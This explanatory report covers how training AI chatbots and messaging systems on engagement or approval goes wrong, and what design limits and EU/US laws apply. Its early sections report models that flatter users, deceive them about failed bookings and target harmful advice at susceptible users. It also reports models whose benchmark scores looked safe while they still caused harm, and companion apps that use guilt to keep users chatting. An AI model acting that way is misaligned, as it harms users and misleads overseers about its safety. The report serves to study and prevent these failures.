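Giving everyone honest advice gets 59.4% approval overall, and giving everyone harmful support gets 11.6%. Giving harmful support only to susceptible users, and honest advice to the rest, gets the highest approval, at 60.6%. A product team might welcome the 1.2-percentage-point gain over full honesty as a modest improvement. If the team then checked 100 random conversations, only about two would involve a susceptible user.

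Standard tests mostly failed to detect flattery and manipulation. Training on user feedback often left the models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. In the therapy setting with 2% susceptible users, the scores were the same as the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful behaviour.

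Filtering worked better. Before training, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classed as harmful. This often reduced the problem, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter didn't flag this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

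The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had never included such reasoning. A reviewer who read only the model's stated motives might therefore have thought they were kind.

### How far simulated users carry over

These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit bad feedback. They can't show how common such feedback is among real people, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful advice. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky acts is unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result makes this less important, since a model could learn the harmful behaviour even if only a small minority of real users rewarded it.

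In the booking setting, any user, not just an unusual one, might thank the assistant for a booking that failed, because users can't see the failure at the time. A real customer would find out later and might complain or stop using the service, but the simulated conversations were too short to include this.

Real ratings support both sides. Users gave Claude more thumbs-up ratings than usual in conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations where this appeared to have happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on distorted advice or adopted distorted value judgements, but above average when they had come to hold false beliefs. Presumably people can regret an action or a judgement once they see where it led, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

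### Models trained to win over an audience

A business that uses a language model to write for customers must compete for their attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different life stories compared pairs of texts and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning texts, and one training method also taught them to predict the audience's explanations.

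The table shows the results of that method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The harm is misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Task | Model | Gain | Harmful texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
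| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in five of the six cases even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify a material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

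The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's posts, for example, means about three more false posts in every hundred. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

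The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people did find the trained model more persuasive, choosing its text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons between product descriptions by the two versions of Llama. But this tests only whether the sales gain carries over to real people. El and Zou note that training on real users' feedback might produce less deception, because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. For example, a buyer can return a watch case that was described as silicone but turns out to be leather.

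### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Some commercial chatbots already write messages that a reward for engagement would favour. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies.

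These figures don't show what caused the behaviour. It may have come from training on engagement, but the companies may instead have asked for clingy characters, or the models may have learned the style from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its researchers had published a method for making conversations longer.

An experiment with 1,161 people measured the effect of such replies. After a 15-minute chat, each person sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

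| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| The chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| The user owes it an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

A bandit rewarded for further messages from the user would soon settle on the last of these six replies. It would also rank every manipulative reply above the friendly goodbye.

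Curiosity kept people talking when a reply hinted at one more thing, and anger led them to write more messages in response to all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a further experiment, such tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app or criticise it to others.

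### What flattery does to the people who like it

People rate flattering advice highly even when it makes them behave worse towards others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 language models side with the user. It uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

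In one experiment, 800 people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

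Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. According to Fortune (2026), people rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses as about equally objective. If users can't tell that a response is biased in their favour, their ratings can't correct the bias. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings would make models more sycophantic, and that companies have little reason to prevent this while sycophancy keeps people coming back.

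Longer exposure had smaller effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those given an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. People with a sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

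The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. The difference in satisfaction was also an exploratory result, and the conversations covered topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. The trial had a group without AI, but that group took surveys only at the start and end, so the weekly comparisons can't show whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than none.

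Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and choose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They often said they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A rating button would have combined these judgements into a single number, and a reward model trained on it would have learned to favour replies that made people feel understood.

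Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users complained about praise at the start of every answer, and some tested the chatbot by proposing bad business plans to see whether it would object. Others, including people coping with trauma or isolation, sought out its affirming replies and found them helpful. People who post in such a forum have probably thought more about chatbots than most users, so they may be better at spotting flattery.

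The same sentence can also support one person and flatter another. Telling Ines that a day off is fine is good advice if she has a fever. If she has skipped every walk this month, the same words may please her just as much, so the system can't distinguish the two cases from a heart reaction.

### What approval still reveals about quality

Approval is still useful. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average score it gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live. A team could use such a score to reject an update that users would clearly dislike.

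This check covered only versions that were not trained to earn hearts. Their differences in approval could have come from many kinds of improvement. In the versions trained on hearts, the reward model still correctly predicted that hearts would rise, but helpfulness scores fell. Approval had become a worse guide to quality because training directly optimised for it.

Users also often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It could recognise a warm tone from the words alone, whereas checking a fact requires knowledge. Training therefore reinforced warmth, the part of approval that was easiest to predict. Han and colleagues concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

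Disapproval may be more informative than approval. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Chai, 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four, so a top rating did little to distinguish one response from another. A reward model that predicted top ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models that predicted whether a response would get at least two or at least three stars, and so learned mainly to avoid bad responses, lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8% respectively.

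## Ways to keep the learning loop serving users

A system trained on engagement or approval keeps any behaviour that raises its score, so its team has to limit which changes a higher score can justify. The team can reward something closer to users' interests, restrict what the system may send, block bad updates, and watch for harm that appears slowly or affects few people. EU and US law already requires some of these limits.

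### Rewarding what users value

The most direct change is to replace clicks in the reward with a measurement of the behaviour the messages are meant to encourage. PEARL's bandit learned from step counts and Oralytics from a toothbrush sensor, so neither could raise its reward with a teasing first line. Where no such measurement exists, a team can use predicted survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items.

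In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether such models correlate with retention.

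Predicted answers are only weakly accurate for any one person, and a survey can reward flattery just as a heart button does. If a message praises Ines and the app asks her about it seconds later, she will probably approve. Asking on Sunday whether the week's messages helped her do what she had planned would be a better test, but the answer comes later and is harder to attribute to a single message.

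The choice of question matters too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until an innocuous question supports an otherwise controversial decision. A messaging team could similarly drift towards the question on which its current messages do best, so it should settle the wording before seeing any results.

A team can also remove the engagement reward for certain subjects. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop had modified their ranking of political and health content. A health app could let its bandit optimise jokes about the weather while keeping reviewed, fixed wording for messages about medicine. The app would then miss any improvements that learning might have made to those medical messages.

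### A weighted sum or a hard limit

Teams often combine several goals into one score by giving each a weight and adding them up, but this means enough clicks can offset any amount of harm in the total.

Suppose the walking app has two drafts for Ines. For each, it predicts the chance that she opens the message, the chance that she would call it worth her time, and the chance that a trained reader would call it manipulative. It then calculates:

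score = opening + 0.5 × worth her time − 0.5 × manipulation

| Draft | Opening | Worth her time | Manipulation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rain has stopped. Ten minutes outside would reach your goal. | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Your group noticed you were missing. See what they said. | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The weighted sum picks the second draft. A hard limit of 0.10 on the manipulation score removes that draft before the app compares the others. Raising the weight on manipulation above about 0.6 would also reverse the result. But if the second draft had a 95% chance of being opened, the weight would have to be about 0.95, so no fixed weight rules out every manipulative message that users are likely to open.

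In Meta's training on hearts, for example, Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward in their weighted mix to protect correct refusals, but safety scores still fell.

A limit has to apply to each message, because a limit on the average can hide harm concentrated on a few users. A model could manipulate the same 2% of users in every message and still satisfy a rule that allows 2% manipulation on average. The simulated chatbots that singled out susceptible users behaved much like this.

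Hard limits also depend on the classifier that enforces them. Suppose it misses 5% of manipulative drafts, and the language model writes ten such drafts for one message. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through, and the selection policy will favour any that do because they attract more opens. Generating fewer drafts reduces this risk. So does having people read some of the messages that passed, since in simulations, models trained on filtered conversations learned harmful behaviour that the filter didn't recognise.

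A strict limit will reject some harmless messages as well. If it rejects every draft, the app can send a reviewed template or nothing.

### Caps, silence and stated preferences

A frequency cap stops a system from gaining visits by sending more and more messages. The evidence for caps is fairly good. Limits set for individual users raised activity at Pinterest and Twitter, and in a Facebook test, sending fewer notifications led to more use after a year. However, visits may fall at first, which is hard for a team to accept if managers judge it on monthly figures.

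The cap should be a fixed rule that the selection policy can't change, and it should cover all channels together. An app that allows one push notification, one email and one text a day can still contact Ines three times in a day.

An app with a cap on messages can still send the maximum every time, so it also needs the option to send nothing and a reward that can favour that option. To learn when sending nothing is better, the app has to withhold some messages at random, which means some people will miss a reminder that would have helped them.

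User controls let people state what they want directly. Few people use them, but feedback from those who do can also improve what others see. A 2022 internal Facebook analysis describes a model that predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%.

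Platforms can get more people to use controls by prompting them or by putting a control on every item. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold. But if only 0.5% of people used a control to begin with, a tenfold increase would still leave 95% not using it, so the default determines what most people get. A cautious default would be a few messages a week with an easy way to ask for more, though some people who would benefit from daily reminders will never ask for them.

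On public platforms, people also use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts they want to hide from others. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals. Strategic use matters less in private messaging, where a control normally affects only the person who uses it, unless the team trains a shared model on the reports.

A stated preference should override exploration. Suppose Ines asks for no more comparisons with other people, but the bandit gives every kind of message a minimum probability of 5%. With one message a day, she would still get about 18 comparisons a year. The app should set the probability of comparisons to zero for her. It then can't learn from her responses whether she has changed her mind, so it would have to ask her.

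Generative AI could let people state such preferences in their own words. Workshop participants saw potential in this but doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences. This approach may work better in coaching and chat, where users are already writing. Opting out should take only one tap or the word "stop".

### Checks that can block a release

Before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. In May 2025, it committed to treating these problems, as well as problems with reliability or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It could block one based on a proxy measurement or testers' impressions, even if user tests looked good.

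OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts and to add tests for sycophancy. It planned to offer some models to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain the known limitations of incremental ones.

There is little public evidence of how these commitments have worked since. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported sycophancy results, so OpenAI did add such tests to its published evaluations. But the published results don't show whether a poor score has ever stopped OpenAI from launching a model that users liked.

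The commitments address the mistake of April 2025, when favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. However, a veto based on impressions slows releases, and staff may reject a useful change because they prefer the old style. A team can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what readers should look for, then showing them old and new messages without saying which are which.

Readers also need to see enough messages to catch rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of messages, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Adding samples from places where harm is likely, such as messages with unusually high predicted engagement or replies to people who are trying to leave, takes less reading than enlarging the random sample.

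Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to decide on releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. If an update must pass every check, more hearts can't make up for more errors. The team should run the checks on the final combined update, since OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial individually.

A slow rollout limits the number of people affected by a fault the checks missed. Suppose 1% of users normally mute an app in a week, and an update raises this to 1.5%. With 10,000 people on each version, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, so the team would probably notice the increase. With 250 on each version, the error is about 1 point, and the team couldn't tell the increase from chance. Teams with small apps therefore have to rely more on reading messages and talking to users.

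Rolling back a faulty model also takes preparation. The team has to keep the previous version ready to run, and it should mark the data that the faulty version collected. Without those marks, the next model may be trained on conversations in which the faulty one had encouraged users to expect flattery. Restoring the previous version can't undo decisions that people made on bad advice.

### Watching for uneven and gradual harm

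Suppose a new policy raises satisfaction by 0.10 points for 95% of users and lowers it by 0.90 for the other 5%. The average rises by 0.05, so the update looks like a small success. Several platforms told the workshop they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, or heavy and light users. Others thought important differences were fairly rare.

Checking many subgroups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference when nothing has changed. A team should choose the main groups in advance and confirm unexpected results with new data. The team may also need sensitive information, such as users' health conditions, to find the people most at risk.

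Another approach is to look at the users most exposed to a type of content, whoever they are. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users, rather than average viewing across all users. A walking app could similarly examine the 5% of users who receive the most messages about the harms of inactivity.

Narrow questions are more likely to detect a change than broad ones. In an internal Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. In another Instagram test, product changes led users to report that bullying was less severe, but no less common. A messaging team could ask users whether any message that week made them feel guilty, and how guilty.

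Some gradual changes are visible in the messages themselves, such as the extra goodbyes at Meta. To track repetition, a team can calculate the effective number of message kinds:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If the walking app sends its four kinds of message equally often, the result is 4. If 85% of messages are of one kind and 5% are of each of the others, the result is about 1.4. A fall is a reason for the team to check for a problem, but it isn't proof of one, because one kind may suit most people. The team still needs to read a sample of messages, since a model can keep repeating the same idea in different words.

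Keeping a small, permanent group of users who receive random choices from the app's approved messages helps distinguish a real preference from a self-reinforcing loop, because it keeps testing messages that the learned policy no longer chooses. The app always applies caps and opt-outs to this group.

Suppose the app has 100,000 users who each get one message a day. Messages chosen by the learned policy have a 20% open rate and random ones 16%. Giving 2,000 people random messages loses about 80 opens a day, or 0.4% of the total. The loss falls entirely on those people, which is a reason to exclude messages with a known risk and to let people leave the group. Keeping the same people in the group for a year makes it possible to measure long-run effects. Rotating people through it spreads the burden, but their behaviour will partly reflect habits they formed under the learned policy.

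### EU rules on manipulation and recommendation

Two EU laws already cover parts of this process: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the AI Act.

| Provision | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their choices |
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | Terms that explain the main factors behind recommendations and any options for changing them |
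| DSA, Article 38 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No manipulative techniques, and no exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publicly spreads information for its users. A walking app that sends only private coaching texts probably isn't one, and the DSA also exempts most small companies from Articles 25 and 27. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already covers.

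The AI Act could apply to the walking app, but only if the harm is significant. It covers the effect of a technique as well as its objective, so a company couldn't escape the Act just by showing that it only wanted more replies. The Act also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so whether it covers behaviour that a system learned by itself is open to dispute.

The European Commission has been using the DSA against what it calls addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists push notifications and the personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission objected partly because TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users. A very large platform therefore needs evidence about how its notifications affect users,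 not only whether users click on them.

TikTok called the findings meritless and could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, with possible fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

The Commission acted against TikTok again in November, this time over the risk that its recommendations would expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

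Enforcement is slow. When EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* appeared, only one of the addictive-design cases had a final decision. In that case, TikTok quickly withdrew a programme that paid people for screen time after the Commission opened an investigation.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would cover far more messaging systems. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on child safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

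Article 10 would prohibit manipulative online interfaces for all businesses, not just platforms. An annex would ban certain practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A bandit's options therefore couldn't include a message such as "someone is waiting for you" when nobody is, and an app couldn't keep asking Ines to return after she had unsubscribed.

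Article 17 would require an off switch for addictive features. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. A team might therefore be responsible for a habit-forming pattern that its algorithm discovered. The features include engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, so an app like Duolingo would probably have to let people switch off its streak reminders.

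Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered switching attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about business models and users' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. The evidence on controls supports the objection, because most people never change a default.

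ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, including books. This is a fair objection to the label but a weaker one to banning deception or guilt, since such tactics can keep people in a conversation even if they aren't addicted.

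*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision and recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A company could then break the law by manipulating someone into chatting longer, even if they bought nothing. But personal circumstances would count only if they were serious enough to impair a person's judgement, so ordinary loneliness or tiredness might not qualify.

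Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions, and either could change the text.

### US chatbot laws and consent to messages

Two early US state laws on companion chatbots are New York's, which took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law also requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. SB 243 requires this notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

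These laws would not cover a daily template about walking, but they might cover an assistant that remembers Ines and talks with her about her feelings. Its operator would have to keep the required notices out of the learning loop, because a system rewarded for longer conversations could otherwise learn to word a break reminder so that people ignore it.

Neither law, as enacted, restricts training for engagement in general. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

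Rules on commercial messages limit whom a system may contact. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, companies generally need consent before they send marketing by email or text. They may write to existing customers about similar products without consent if every message offers a simple way to opt out. EU data protection law also lets people object at any time to profiling for direct marketing.

In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act allows marketing emails without prior consent, but it prohibits misleading subject lines and gives senders ten business days to act on an opt-out. Rules under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally require prior written consent for marketing texts sent with automatic dialling equipment. An offer to upgrade the app would count as marketing, but a reminder to take a pill may not.

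An adaptive messaging system has to check consent before the selection policy runs, and must never include people who have refused consent in its exploration. A team that optimises subject lines also needs to check them for accuracy, because a misleading line may perform best in a test and still be illegal.
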